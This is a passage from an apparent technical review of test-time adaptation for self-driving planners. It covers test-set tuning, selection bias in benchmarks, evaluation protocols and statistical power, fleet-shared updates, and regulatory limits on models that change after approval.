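The main results use a weight of 1. If Fang and colleagues fixed this value in advance, the experiment is only a check, and choosing the weight added nothing to the score. If they picked it from these results, some of the 29.5% comes from that choice. That part would be small, about 2 centimetres or 4.5 percentage points of recovery relative to neighbouring weights. Every weight improved on the frozen model, so the finding that adaptation helps UniAD doesn't depend on this choice.

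Fang and colleagues also did not tune everything they could have. Across five models and two measures, a weight of 1 was best in seven cases and a weight of 3 in the other three, but they kept 1 as the default for all models. They used the same default settings for fog, snow and brightness. The adapted layers do differ between models, from 1,184 parameters in ST-P3 to 30,208 in UniAD, which they attribute to differences in architecture.

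### Two accounts of Centaur's candidate weights

Centaur's sample of 100 candidate paths favours those with a high average score. Sima and colleagues write in the main text that these are average scores "on the test set", but in the supplement that they come from navtrain, the training split.

If the supplement is right, the weights are part of the trained system, like its other parameters. If the main text is right, the adaptation used information from test labels, because computing a path's true score requires a map and the recorded positions of other road users. A car would not have these scores for the drive ahead.

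The practical effect is probably small in either case. Each weight is an average over thousands of frames, so it contains almost no information about any one of them. It could contain information about the test set as a whole, such as how often driving straight ahead is safe, but navtrain and navtest come from the same collection of recordings, so their averages should be similar. The difference would matter more if the test drives came from another city or from heavy snow. The supplement is more specific and probably correct, but confirming this would require checking the code.

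Test results may also have influenced the number of past frames. Sima and colleagues compared one, two, three and four frames on navtest, using the variant that groups paths by score. The results were 91.4, 91.3, 91.5 and 91.8, and Centaur uses four frames. Even if they chose four because of this comparison, that choice can explain at most about half a point of the gain.

### A test set built from one planner's failures

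Centaur's largest gain, from 56.5 to 74.1, was on the 229 difficult frames of navsafe. To build this set, Sima and colleagues first sorted the navtest clips by the performance of Hydra-MDP, the frozen planner they compare with Centaur. Annotators then looked through the clips and assigned frames to categories such as roundabouts and bad weather, and the process started again.

Testing only on the frames that a planner failed favours almost any changed version of it. Suppose a planner fails on 150 of 1,000 frames, and each frame scores 0 for a failure and 100 for a success, so its average is 85. An update with no overall benefit then fixes 30 of these failures and causes 30 new ones. The average over all frames is still 85, but the average on the 150 originally failed frames rises from 0 to 20, because that set includes all the fixed frames and none of the new failures.

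This is regression to the mean: results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when something about the measurement changes. The selection for navsafe was milder than in the example, since annotators chose the frames and Hydra-MDP still scored 56.5. The other planners nevertheless show the pattern one would expect:

| Planner | navtest leaderboard | navsafe, reported overall | navsafe, average from categories | Yellow lights | Bad weather |
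|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP, frozen | 91.3 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| TransFuser, frozen | 83.9 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| LTF, frozen | 83.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| Centaur | 92.1 | 74.1 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 60.2 |

The fourth column weights each category's score by its number of frames. Hydra-MDP leads LTF by almost 8 points on the leaderboard, where its entry combines three models. It trails LTF by 9 points in the category average for navsafe, although it is slightly ahead in the reported overall scores. In bad weather, LTF without any adaptation scores higher than Centaur. LTF may cope better with rain because it uses only cameras, but TransFuser, which uses both cameras and lidar, also beats Hydra-MDP in bad weather.

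Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain all of Centaur's gain. Centaur is about 10 points ahead of LTF in the category average, and it also improved on navtest as a whole, where frames were not chosen because Hydra-MDP had failed on them. But the 17.6-point increase on navsafe probably overstates how much adaptation helps in difficult scenes. Frames on which an unrelated planner had failed would give a fairer comparison between Hydra-MDP and Centaur.

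### Defaults, sensitivity and missing validation data

Researchers can avoid tuning on the test set by using fixed defaults. In their timed tests, Sreeram and colleagues ran every method with the settings its developers supplied. This keeps a new study from favouring one method, but the developers may have chosen those settings on the same benchmark. Cygert and colleagues point out that most papers list their final settings without explaining the choice. Defaults can still work better than tuned settings, as in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, where CoTTA did better with its default learning rate than with one tuned on ImageNet-C.

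If a method works about equally well over a wide range of settings, it matters little how they were chosen. Lim and colleagues tuned their method on 5% of one stream that they kept out of the test, used the same settings on every benchmark, and found that small changes made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the choice matters little for their method, but the results for EATA show that the same can't be assumed of others. Changing one setting slightly also reveals little about how a method performs when several settings are poorly chosen together.

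The hardest objection to answer is that labelled validation data don't exist for conditions nobody anticipated. A team with plenty of labelled drives in fog could train on them directly. Substitutes such as data from other disturbances may not resemble the conditions the car will meet. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) compared a frozen model with four adaptation methods under 675 combinations of corruption, severity, type of data stream and random seed. The frozen model was best in 339. The order of the images also mattered. In 270 further comparisons, the same images appeared in random order and in an order where similar images followed one another, and the best choice changed in 157.

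The same study also tested a selector that chose between the methods without test labels. On types of corruption left out of its development, it came within 0.31 percentage points of the best choice on average. The test images were small photographs with artificial corruptions, so a similar selector for driving would still have to be shown to work in real fog. Until then, a score obtained with settings chosen using test labels describes a planner that the team could not have picked before the drive.

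## A test protocol that separates lasting gains from the effect of exposure

Many of the distortions described so far come from choices that a team makes after it already has the test drives, such as which of them to adapt on or which learning rate to report. A protocol can settle these choices in advance. Suppose a team wants to know how well a planner adapted to fog would drive on new foggy drives:

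1. State the deployment. A car that meets fog without warning has to adapt online, while a fleet that downloads a new model overnight can adapt on yesterday's drives. The deployment also determines when the model resets, which computer it runs on and what counts as a new drive.
2. Divide the recordings by drive, place and date, never by frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly copies, familiar streets can raise a score, and drives from one day share parked cars and roadworks. For a shuttle bus on a fixed route, the two sides may share streets but not dates.
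3. Choose every setting on other conditions, such as rain and snow, and then freeze it. This includes the starting checkpoint, the number of passes and the reset interval.
4. Release the frames of each test drive in time order and at the camera's own rate, as Sreeram and colleagues do in their test with hard deadlines.
5. Store each plan before the next frame arrives, and never replace it.
6. Score every frame, including the start-up period. If a plan is late, score what remains of the previous plan, because the car would still be following it.
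7. Run the same settings on clear drives, and report the worst drives as well as the average.

An average gain can hide large losses on a few drives. If adaptation raises the score by 4 points on 45 drives and lowers it by 20 points on the other five, the average still rises by 1.6 points. Reporting the share of drives that got worse and the average change on the worst tenth would show these losses.

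The test for online adaptation described earlier, which replaces later frames with other images, can also check steps 4 and 5. The tester has to repeat the whole procedure, including any adaptation before the drive, and allow for normal variation between runs.

### Choosing settings before the test

OASIS, the driving-scene benchmark in Volpi's overview, separates training, validation and deployment. In *On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Volpi, De Jorge and colleagues (2022) chose each method's settings on eight simulated sequences, each joining five drives through different places and weather. They then ran each method once, with those settings, on 25 sequences of real images. The model received one image at a time.

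These are some of the changes in score relative to the frozen model, in per cent:

| Method | Validation | Real fog, rain, night and snow | Real streets, artificial weather | Real streets, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, restarted for every image | +8.5 | +4.9 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Tent, reset when classes disappear | +8.3 | +7.3 | +9.1 | +0.9 |
| Pseudo-labels, reset when classes disappear | +7.2 | +8.2 | +9.0 | 0.0 |
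| Pseudo-labels, no reset | −19.9 | −11.7 | −9.4 | −17.4 |

The reset in the second and third rows happens when the adapted model predicts fewer classes than the frozen one over recent frames.

Volpi and colleagues report that the methods that did best in validation generally did best in the test too. Across the 12 methods that used no test labels, the rank correlation between validation and test results is about 0.9 for real weather and 0.6 for artificial weather. But a team that picked the validation winner would have chosen the method in the first row, which gained 4.9% in real bad weather, while another method gained 8.2%. That team should report 4.9%, because it could not have known which method would do best in the test.

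The last column shows why step 7 is necessary. On ordinary street images, where the frozen model was already fairly good, no label-free method helped much, and pseudo-labels without a reset made performance much worse.

The frozen model should also be the best one available. Volpi and colleagues found that in real bad weather, Tent raised the score of a model with ordinary training from 29.5 to 31.5. If they had reported only this 2-point gain, readers would not know that another version, trained on images with heavily randomised colours and other changes, scored 33.6 without adaptation.

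### One frame at a time

In *Technical Report for ICCV 2023 Visual Continual Learning Challenge*, Sójka, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a segmentation contest at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in which they came third. The organisers used SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, and a model trained on clear days. Each 401-frame video starts in clear daylight, drifts towards rain, fog or night until the middle, and then drifts back. The rules required teams to process the frames in order, produce a prediction as each one arrived, and reset the model before the next video. The organisers kept the test labels secret.

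Immediate prediction prevents the end of a video from improving predictions at its beginning, and the reset prevents adaptation on one test video from helping with the next. The Workshop on Visual Continual Learning's *Challenge on Continual Test-time Adaptation for Object Detection* (2023) also banned extra data and required teams to choose their settings on the validation videos. But teams ran their own models and uploaded a file of results, so a team could have secretly adapted on every test video first and uploaded a file in the same format.

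The segmentation contest ranked teams by

overall = mIoU − 2 × (mIoU at the start − mIoU in the middle)

where mIoU measures overlap with the correct regions, the start is the first 20 frames, and the middle is frames 180 to 220. The formula puts weight on the hardest part of the drive, which is sensible, but it also rewards damage in clear weather. If a method's score on the first 20 frames fell by 5 points and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by nearly 10. Reporting the three scores separately avoids this.

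Only six validation videos had both labels and the full drift from clear weather and back. Sójka and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two settings on these videos, and the overall score ranged from 40.3 to 50.2, although mIoU stayed between 58.0 and 58.8. Their final method scored 50.2 on the six videos and 24.7 on the test server. Its mIoU was higher on the server, at 71.4 against 58.8, but the drop between the start and the middle was 23.3 points instead of 4.3. The test videos may have contained harsher changes, and choosing settings on only six videos may have inflated the validation score. Sójka and colleagues give no server score for the frozen model, so the gain from adaptation on the test videos is unknown. A server could make this gain measurable by automatically scoring the frozen model with every entry.

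### Hidden labels and hidden recordings

A test server usually hides only the labels. In Waymo's 2025 end-to-end challenge, for example, teams uploaded a predicted path for each listed test frame, not the model that produced it. Hiding the labels prevents teams from training directly on the answers, but a team that has the images can still adapt its model to them.

Several recent challenges leave it unclear whether teams may adapt on test scenes. For the 2025 NAVSIM challenge, OpenDriveLab (2025) prohibited future frames, private datasets and attempts to hack the test set. The ban on future frames should rule out adapting on frame 44 before planning for frame 40. It's less clear whether a team could adapt on other test scenes, because the general rules don't mention adaptation without labels. According to NAVSIM's *Submitting to the leaderboard*, the server computes every score with the official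 script, which prevents teams from using different definitions of the metric. NAVSIM limited teams to one upload a day, so a team that uploaded every day between the release of the test set on 28 April and the deadline on 11 May could have compared about 13 versions. On the older leaderboard for navtest, the organisers periodically remove entries without open code, so that others can at least look for pre-exposure.

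The RoboSense Challenge of 2025, with 143 teams, took a different approach in each track. In *Track #3* (2025), teams trained lidar detectors on some sensor positions, and the organisers tested them on others. Teams had the unlabelled test scans for a month, ran their own models and uploaded the results. The rules allowed training only on data that the competition provided, which included the test scans. But Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *The RoboSense Challenge* that methods should work without fine-tuning for each sensor position, which suggests that adapting on the test scans was against the spirit of the track. The five winning entries they describe relied on better training data, new ways of representing the scans and averaging over transformed copies of the input.

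In another RoboSense track, the task was to adapt detectors to new platforms, using labelled scans from cars and unlabelled scans from drones and four-legged robots. *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026) describes an entry that repeatedly trained a detector on its own pseudo-labels for the new platform. This was pre-exposure if the scored scans were among the unlabelled ones, and held-out adaptation if they were separate. The rules of such a contest should specify which of the two it measures.

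In its rules for *Track #1*, on answering questions about driving scenes, the 2025 RoboSense Challenge openly invited teams to improve their models using feedback from the public leaderboard. This also applied in the final phase, which made up 80% of the final score, so the winning scores may include a selection effect.

*Bench2Drive* (2024) provides a standard training set and 220 short test routes covering 44 kinds of scenario. The standard data make models easier to compare, but the test routes are public, so developers can run them as often as they like while choosing settings.

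NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) has the strictest arrangement. Teams submit their driving model in a software container, and the organisers run it on private scenarios, so teams never receive the test images and can't adapt the model on them before submitting. Each team has three official submissions a month, and models may not use information that would be unavailable to them while driving. That wording seems to permit online adaptation. The challenge's main page doesn't specify whether a model may keep its updated parameters from one scenario to the next, which would turn earlier test scenarios into adaptation data.

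| Protocol | Who has the test inputs | Main safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | Researchers | Settings fixed on simulated data, one test run | Unreported test runs |
| SHIFT, 2023 | Teams | Immediate prediction, reset for each video | Secret adaptation before the upload |
| NAVSIM, 2025 | Teams | Ban on future frames, scoring on a server | Adaptation on other test scenes |
| RoboSense Track 3 | Teams, for a month | Hidden labels, no outside data | Adaptation on the test scans |
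| Bench2Drive | Everyone | Standard training data and routes | Settings chosen on the test routes |
| AlpaSim, 2026 | Organisers | Organisers run the model | Learning carried between scenarios |

None of these protocols measures the exposure effect, because none runs the same method both with and without access to the evaluated drives.

### One experiment with all five access conditions

To measure that effect for a given planner, a team could record 100 foggy drives of equal length and divide them into sets A and B, with 50 drives each and no street in both. It adapts one copy of the planner on A and another on B, with the same settings and the same number of passes. It then scores both copies on all 100 drives. Every drive now has a score from a planner that adapted on it and another from a planner that adapted on an equal amount of other data:

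exposure effect = ½ × [(A-planner on A − B-planner on A) + (B-planner on B − A-planner on B)]

Here is an invented example:

| | Scored on A | Scored on B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner adapted on A | 80 | 73 |
| Planner adapted on B | 75 | 76 |

The exposure effect is ½ × (5 + 3), or 4 points, since the average score is 78 with pre-exposure and 74 with held-out adaptation. If the team had tested only the planner adapted on A and compared its scores on the two sets, it would have found a difference of 7 points. With only the B-planner, it would have found 1 point. Both figures are wrong because the drives in A are easier. In the full design, each set and each planner appears once on each side of the comparison, so differences between the sets and between the planners cancel.

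For the other conditions, the team runs the frozen planner and then the online method on the same 100 drives, resetting the online method wherever it would be reset in the deployed car. On a 100-frame drive, an online planner adapts on at most 100 frames, while the offline planners have 5,000. To compare them on equal amounts of data, the team should add a held-out planner that adapts in one pass over a single other drive.

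To test pre-exposure with settings chosen by test labels, the team tries, say, 15 configurations on A and keeps the one that scores best. It then adapts and scores with that configuration on B. Any advantage over the original settings that remains on B comes from settings that suit fog better, and the part that disappears was probably luck. Repeating this with A and B swapped uses all the drives.

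The results could show several patterns, some of them at once:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Held-out and pre-exposed planners far above frozen and close together | Almost all of the gain is transferable |
| Pre-exposed planner far above frozen, held-out planner close to it | The gain is limited to the evaluated recordings |
| Pre-exposed planner below held-out planner | Adaptation has fitted errors on particular frames |
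| Online planner below held-out planner early in each drive, level with it later | The start-up period is the problem, and adapting beforehand would help |
| Online planner above held-out planner late in each drive | Adjusting to the present street or fog adds something that earlier drives can't |
| Gain over frozen only with settings chosen by test labels | The team could not have obtained the gain without labels |
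| All adapted planners below frozen | The car should keep the frozen planner |

If the exposure effect is large, a second division of the drives, in which A and B cover the same streets on different dates, can help find the cause. If the effect disappears, the planner had mostly learned the streets, and a vehicle that repeats its route, such as a shuttle bus, could use that knowledge again. If the effect remains, the planner had learned details of those particular drives that won't recur, such as the traffic and parked cars.

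A team needs to define "close together" before the experiment. It might decide that an exposure effect within 1 point of zero wouldn't matter. An interval from −0.5 to +0.8 would then show that exposure is unimportant for this planner. An interval from −5 to +6 also includes zero, but it would be too wide to show whether exposure matters.

### Counting drives instead of frames

Fifty drives of 100 frames give 5,000 scores but far fewer independent observations. With m frames in each drive and a correlation of ρ between the scores of frames from the same drive:

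effective number of frames = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the 5,000 frames carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. Treating all 5,000 as independent would make the margin of error too small by a factor of 4.6.

Resampling whole drives, a form of the bootstrap, avoids the need to estimate ρ:

1. Draw 100 drives at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw 50 from A and 50 from B.
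2. Keep all frames of each drawn drive, with their scores under all five conditions.
3. Calculate the transferable gain and the exposure effect for this sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If several drives come from one street or one foggy morning, the team should resample streets or mornings instead of individual drives. The procedure also treats the adapted planners as fixed, although different adaptation drives would have produced different planners. To include that variation, the team has to repeat the adaptation with several random divisions into A and B.

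For an average score, the number of drives needed to detect a difference δ at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of success, is about

n = 7.85 × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation, across drives, of the difference between the two conditions. If s is 10 points, detecting an exposure effect of 4 points takes about 49 drives, and detecting 2 points takes 196.

Success rates need more data. With ten routes, one route moves the rate by 10 points. Testing five models on the same ten routes, as Fang and colleagues did in CARLA, doesn't give fifty independent routes, because a hard junction can defeat all five. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of routes, each set needs

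n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To reliably distinguish 45% from 55%, a team would need 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390, independent routes for each planner. The full Bench2Drive set has only 220, so the smallest difference a team could reliably detect with it would be about 13 points.

Pairing can reduce the number considerably. If both planners drive the same routes, those on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. Only routes with different outcomes matter. If d is the share of such routes,

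n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose adaptation turns failure into success on 15% of the routes and success into failure on 5%. Then d is 0.20, δ is 0.10, and about 150 routes are enough. If the two planners' outcomes on a route were unrelated, d would be 0.505 and the formula would again give 390. Pairing therefore helps only if the same routes tend to be hard for both planners. This should usually be true of the frozen and adapted versions of one model, although randomness in the simulator makes their outcomes less correlated.

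Repeated runs reduce that randomness. NVIDIA plans one or two extra runs for the leading teams in its challenge. Repeats can't replace new routes, since ten routes driven twenty times still cover only ten situations. Bench2Drive has an average of five routes for each type of scenario, so its routes aren't fully independent, and it is safer to resample whole scenario types. Small differences on its leaderboard mean little. Two entries score 86.87 and 86.77, a gap of 0.10 points, while avoiding a single collision with a vehicle on an otherwise perfect route would add 0.18 points to a model's average.

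### What papers should disclose

A reader can judge an adaptation result if the paper reports:

- the deployment it models and the access condition for every row of results;
- the recordings used for adaptation, and how they differ from the test drives in place and date;
- every signal used besides images, such as the car's measured position or a map;
- how many configurations the researchers tried, and which data and labels they used to choose one;
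- when the model resets, and what triggers the reset;
- the frame rate, the processor and the treatment of late plans;
- the raw scores of the frozen and adapted models, not only a recovery rate;
- results for the start-up period, clear conditions and the worst drives;
- the number of independent drives or routes, the number of repeated runs and an interval for each difference.

Most of these items need only a sentence each. Measured position belongs on the list because it can reveal some of the correct answers, as in P²-TTA.

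### Costs and limits

The full experiment requires 40 adaptation runs, 10 for five random divisions of the drives and 30 for 15 configurations on both sets. If each took 7.6 hours, like the CodeMerge run described earlier, the total would be about 300 hours on one processor. A team with less computing time could skip the search over configurations, since the frozen planner and the two planners from a single division are enough for a first estimate of the transferable gain and the exposure effect.

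Suitable recordings may be harder to find than computing time. A hundred foggy drives through separate streets are difficult to collect, and splitting them leaves only fifty for each adaptation run. Adding artificial fog to clear recordings would provide enough data, but the results would then apply only to artificial fog. Organisers also need a long time to run every model on private data. NVIDIA warns that evaluations in the larger of its two tracks may take nearly ten times as long as before.

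A protocol based on recordings has the limits of open-loop tests, although the 2025 version of NAVSIM reduces them by adding synthetic views and traffic that reacts to the car. Zhao and colleagues found a gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores in BridgeSim, so a team that makes claims about driving should repeat the main comparison in closed loop. The access conditions need new definitions for closed-loop tests, because the images depend on how the planner drives. Pre-exposure would mean practising on the evaluated routes without feedback about collisions or other infractions, and held-out adaptation would mean practising for just as long on other routes.

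## Which deployments offline adaptation resembles, and when its gains carry over

A fair test has to match the way a vehicle would get its adapted planner. Four deployments cover most of the possibilities:

| Deployment | Data available before a plan | Matching access condition |
|---|---|---|
| A car meets sudden fog | This drive so far | Online |
| A shuttle repeats a fixed route | Earlier days on the same streets | Held-out adaptation, with shared streets |
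| A fleet records a new city, adapts centrally and releases an update | Everything recorded before the release | Held-out adaptation, divided by date |
| Vehicles share adapted models while driving | Everything the fleet has recorded so far | Online, for the fleet as a whole |

No row matches pre-exposure, since nobody can record a drive before it takes place. How misleading a pre-exposed score is depends on how much of what was recorded will recur. In the earlier invented example, the frozen planner scored 60, the held-out planner 74 and the pre-exposed planner 78. Suppose that, of the 4 points separating the held-out and pre-exposed planners, 2 come from knowing the streets and 2 from details of the recorded drives, such as parked cars.

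When a car drives into sudden fog, its model initially scores 60. Online adaptation raises the score to 75 after 20 frames, or ten seconds. The score of a model already exposed to the fog does not measure how the car performs during those ten seconds.

A shuttle that adapts on yesterday's foggy runs should score about 76 tomorrow, because it will drive the same streets past different parked cars. The pre-exposed score is then 2 points too high. If the operator moved the shuttle to another route, that score would be 4 points too high.

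A fleet's central update should also score about 76 on the streets the fleet recorded and 74 elsewhere in the city. None of these figures applies if the fleet recorded no fog.

When vehicles share models, the first to reach a fog bank is no better off than a car on its own. A car that arrives ten minutes later can download a planner already adapted to that street in that fog, so it could start at about 76.

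A poor pre-exposed score is usually more informative than a good one, because a method that gains almost nothing on recordings it has adapted to is unlikely to gain much on new drives. The Office-Home results show that there are exceptions.

### The case for adapting before release

Chen and colleagues consider offline adaptation too slow for a deployed system with limited computing power. Their example is a detector in an unfamiliar northern city in heavy snow, where the streets and the weather change together. In tests that combined a new dataset with artificial disturbances, their online method achieved a 161.5% relative improvement over the frozen detector.

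But a taxi operator rarely arrives in a new city so abruptly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, spent most of a year preparing in Denver. The local newspaper Westword reported that a dozen of its vehicles had been mapping the city for five months with employees in the driver's seat. *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) put the start of fully autonomous rides a few weeks after July 2026, ten months after the company arrived. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that driverless testing began there in October 2026. In Toronto, Waymo aims to carry its first riders in 2028. Experts quoted in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) think the company can learn to handle snow, but that this will take more training data and time.

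According to *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo compares its system's driving in a new city with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the AI where necessary. It then validates the changes through real driving and simulation, and distributes them in regular software releases. Each new city brings fewer local peculiarities, according to the post, as one would expect if earlier improvements carried over, but the post gives no figures.

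Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, in places such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. The company uses closed courses to teach the system to respond to lost traction on ice, and simulation to prepare it for rare events. PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) describes further fine-tuning after a winter in Philadelphia and other cities.

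These accounts all come from one company, Waymo, which doesn't say in them whether the training used labels. An operator with months to prepare can label many of its recordings, so Waymo's updates may make little use of the label-free methods that adaptation researchers study. Its practice supports collecting data and training centrally before a service opens, but it isn't evidence for any particular adaptation method.

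The best argument for a central update is that engineers can test it before any passenger depends on it. They can run the exact model they plan to release through thousands of simulated scenes, compare it with the current version and reject it if it drives worse. With online adaptation, engineers can test the procedure that updates the parameters, but they can't test the parameters a car will use in next week's fog because those don't exist yet.

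Waymo's cars respond to the weather as they drive. According to the winter post, the system distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, and adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. The cars also share data on road conditions with the rest of the fleet in the city. A model with fixed parameters can do all of this by taking the state of the road as an input. Waymo calls these responses "consistent and thoroughly tested", a claim that would be harder to make about a model whose parameters kept changing.

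### Testing an update on later drives

Even when a team can prepare offline, the right test is held-out adaptation rather than a pre-exposed score, because the update will be used after the recordings end. A fleet that records a city from September to January and releases an update in March, for example, will use that update in April. The team could adapt the planner on the recordings through December and score it on those from January. The same streets can appear in both sets, as they can for the shuttle.

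This test is harder to run for winter driving, because recordings from one winter mostly help in the next and few teams can wait a year for a result. Teams can instead adapt the planner on recordings of snow from other regions and score it on the first snow in the new city. Waymo could do this in Minneapolis. When it began driving there in November 2025, it had already tested in heavier snow in Michigan, California and New York State (Waymo, 2025). If Waymo used snow in Minneapolis to score its models from before and after that testing, the difference would estimate the gain that carries over. Its posts on new cities and on winter driving don't include this comparison.

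Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. The analysis does not measure winter driving, because it covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where heavy snow is rare. It also does not measure the benefit of an update, because it compares the system with human drivers instead of an earlier version.

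A central update also takes time to reach the road. Suppose a city has 12 weeks of snow. If the fleet records data for four weeks, and the company then trains for one and validates for three, the update arrives with four weeks of snow left. If the held-out gain is 14 points, the average gain over that winter is 14 × 4 / 12, or about 4.7 points. The full 14 points are available the following winter if the snow and traffic are similar.

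### Vehicles that share a model while driving

Sharing updates during a drive can shorten the delay to less than a minute. Gérin, Halin and colleagues, in *Multi-Stream Cellular Test-Time Adaptation of Real-Time Models Evolving in Dynamic Environments*, a paper from a 2024 CVPR workshop, divided a simulated region into cells, such as a forest, a motorway and a dense residential area. Their system works as follows:

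1. Each vehicle runs a small model, the student, which assigns a class to every pixel of its camera images.
2. The vehicles in a cell send some of their images to a server.
3. A large model on the server, the teacher, labels images at a rate of one every three seconds. The server stores the latest 100 with their labels.
4. Every 30 seconds, the server trains the cell's student on the stored images and sends the new weights to all vehicles in the cell.
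5. A vehicle that enters another cell switches immediately to that cell's student.

The researchers pretrained the students on the first two hours of simulated driving and tested them on the next three. They scored each model on images from a 30-second window around the present and also on images from five minutes later. The scores are overlap with the correct regions, in per cent, averaged over the three hours:

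| Student model | Clear weather, now | Clear weather, 5 min later | Changing weather, now | Changing weather, 5 min later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all locations, frozen | 45.4 | 45.4 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| One per vehicle, adapted alone | 42.2 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 40.9 |
| One for all locations, adapted by the fleet | 47.4 | 46.1 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| One per location, frozen | 54.4 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
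| One per location, adapted by the fleet | 55.2 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 48.4 |

A vehicle that adapted on only its own images did worse than the frozen common model in every column. Adapting on images pooled from the fleet gave better results than the frozen model.

The fourth row is close to held-out adaptation because its students learned from earlier driving in the same kind of location and were then frozen. They apparently learned from the teacher's labels, since frozen students scored much higher in a parallel experiment that used the simulator's correct labels. In clear weather, the frozen students scored 9.0 points higher than the common model. Live updates added only 0.8 points, and on images from five minutes later, the updated model scored 2.2 points lower than the frozen one.

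In changing weather, preparing a student for each location gained only 1.2 points, while live updates added 3.9. Most of the benefit from live updates was short-lived. Five minutes later, the adapted students were 0.4 points behind the frozen ones, although in the last hour alone they were still 1.4 points ahead. This is probably because 100 images cover only five minutes at the teacher's rate, so a small student specialises in what the fleet has just seen.

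This suggests that an operator can use offline adaptation before release to prepare for lasting features of a place, but needs a faster method for brief changes such as a passing shower. However, the experiment measured the labelling of simulated images and didn't test driving. The AdaptAV system described earlier used a physical vehicle, but only one.

### Rules for a model that changes after approval

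A model that changes every 30 seconds fits poorly with the way authorities approve vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, has summarised a United Nations working document on AI in cars. According to the summary, learning in regulated safety systems "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again, and distribute as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. This procedure accommodates central updates but not gradient updates during a drive. The working document describes how regulated systems work and is not itself a regulation.

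A manufacturer might argue that re-estimating normalisation statistics is a fixed function of the approved software, like a camera's automatic exposure, rather than training. The summary doesn't settle whether it counts as training.

The UN has also drafted a regulation specifically for automated driving systems, No. 185, but as of early December 2026 it has not been adopted and cannot be before late January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. In June, UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force about a month later.

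Under the draft, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Japan's representative explained the approach at a meeting in March, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. A parallel global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also combines validation before deployment with monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal that an update has made driving worse, but only once the update is on the road.

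In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine how a company manages its data, development, validation and model changes, so that individual model updates would not need a new approval. This approach might eventually leave more room for models that change. The same month, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, including how hard it is to reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. Adaptation during a drive would make this harder, because investigators would need the parameters from the moment of the crash as well as the software version.

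Other rules apply outside this process. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the European Union's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The road safety agency is taking comments on an update until July 2027, and one proposed chapter covers improvements after deployment. Following ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, does not by itself permit a manufacturer to change a model in service, because the specification is not an approval rule.

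### Conditions for a gain to carry over

A gain measured on recordings should carry over to the road if the following conditions hold. A single unmet condition can cancel the gain.

1. **The later drives take place in the same conditions.** "Snow" covers anything from a light dusting to a whiteout, on roads that may be slushy or icy. A planner adapted to falling snow may detect other cars better through the flakes and still brake too late on ice, which can change the correct plan without much change in the image.

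2. **The team measured the gain on new drives.** A shuttle's planner may have adapted to the outline of a van that stood at one stop throughout the recordings. Its score on those recordings includes a benefit that disappears when the van leaves.

3. **Enough data arrive in time.** No fleet could have recorded New Orleans in deep snow before its recent once-in-a-century snowfall, so Waymo prepares for such events in simulation. Dividing the data too finely also causes shortages. When Gérin and colleagues trained a separate student for each of 42 combinations of location, weather and time of day, the frozen students scored 34.9%, compared with 47.6% for one common student.

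4. **The deployed system has the computing power that the test assumed.** A server can make many passes over the data, but a vehicle that relies on it keeps its old parameters when the connection fails. That could happen in a tunnel, just as the light changes.

5. **The updates remain stable for as long as the vehicle uses them.** Some methods that gained at first collapsed on long streams of images. Sharing raises the stakes, because a server that sends out new weights every 30 seconds can pass a collapsed model to every vehicle in a cell before anyone notices.

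6. **The adaptation signal tracks safety.** In changing weather, Gérin and colleagues' location models scored 52.7% with the teacher's labels and 66.2% with correct ones, so the teacher's mistakes were costly. Even correct labels would not guarantee safer driving. A distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that missing one hardly affects the overlap score.

7. **A closed-loop test confirms the gain.** A planner can move closer to the human path on recordings and still crash more often when it drives, as one version of openpilot did after extra training on human driving.

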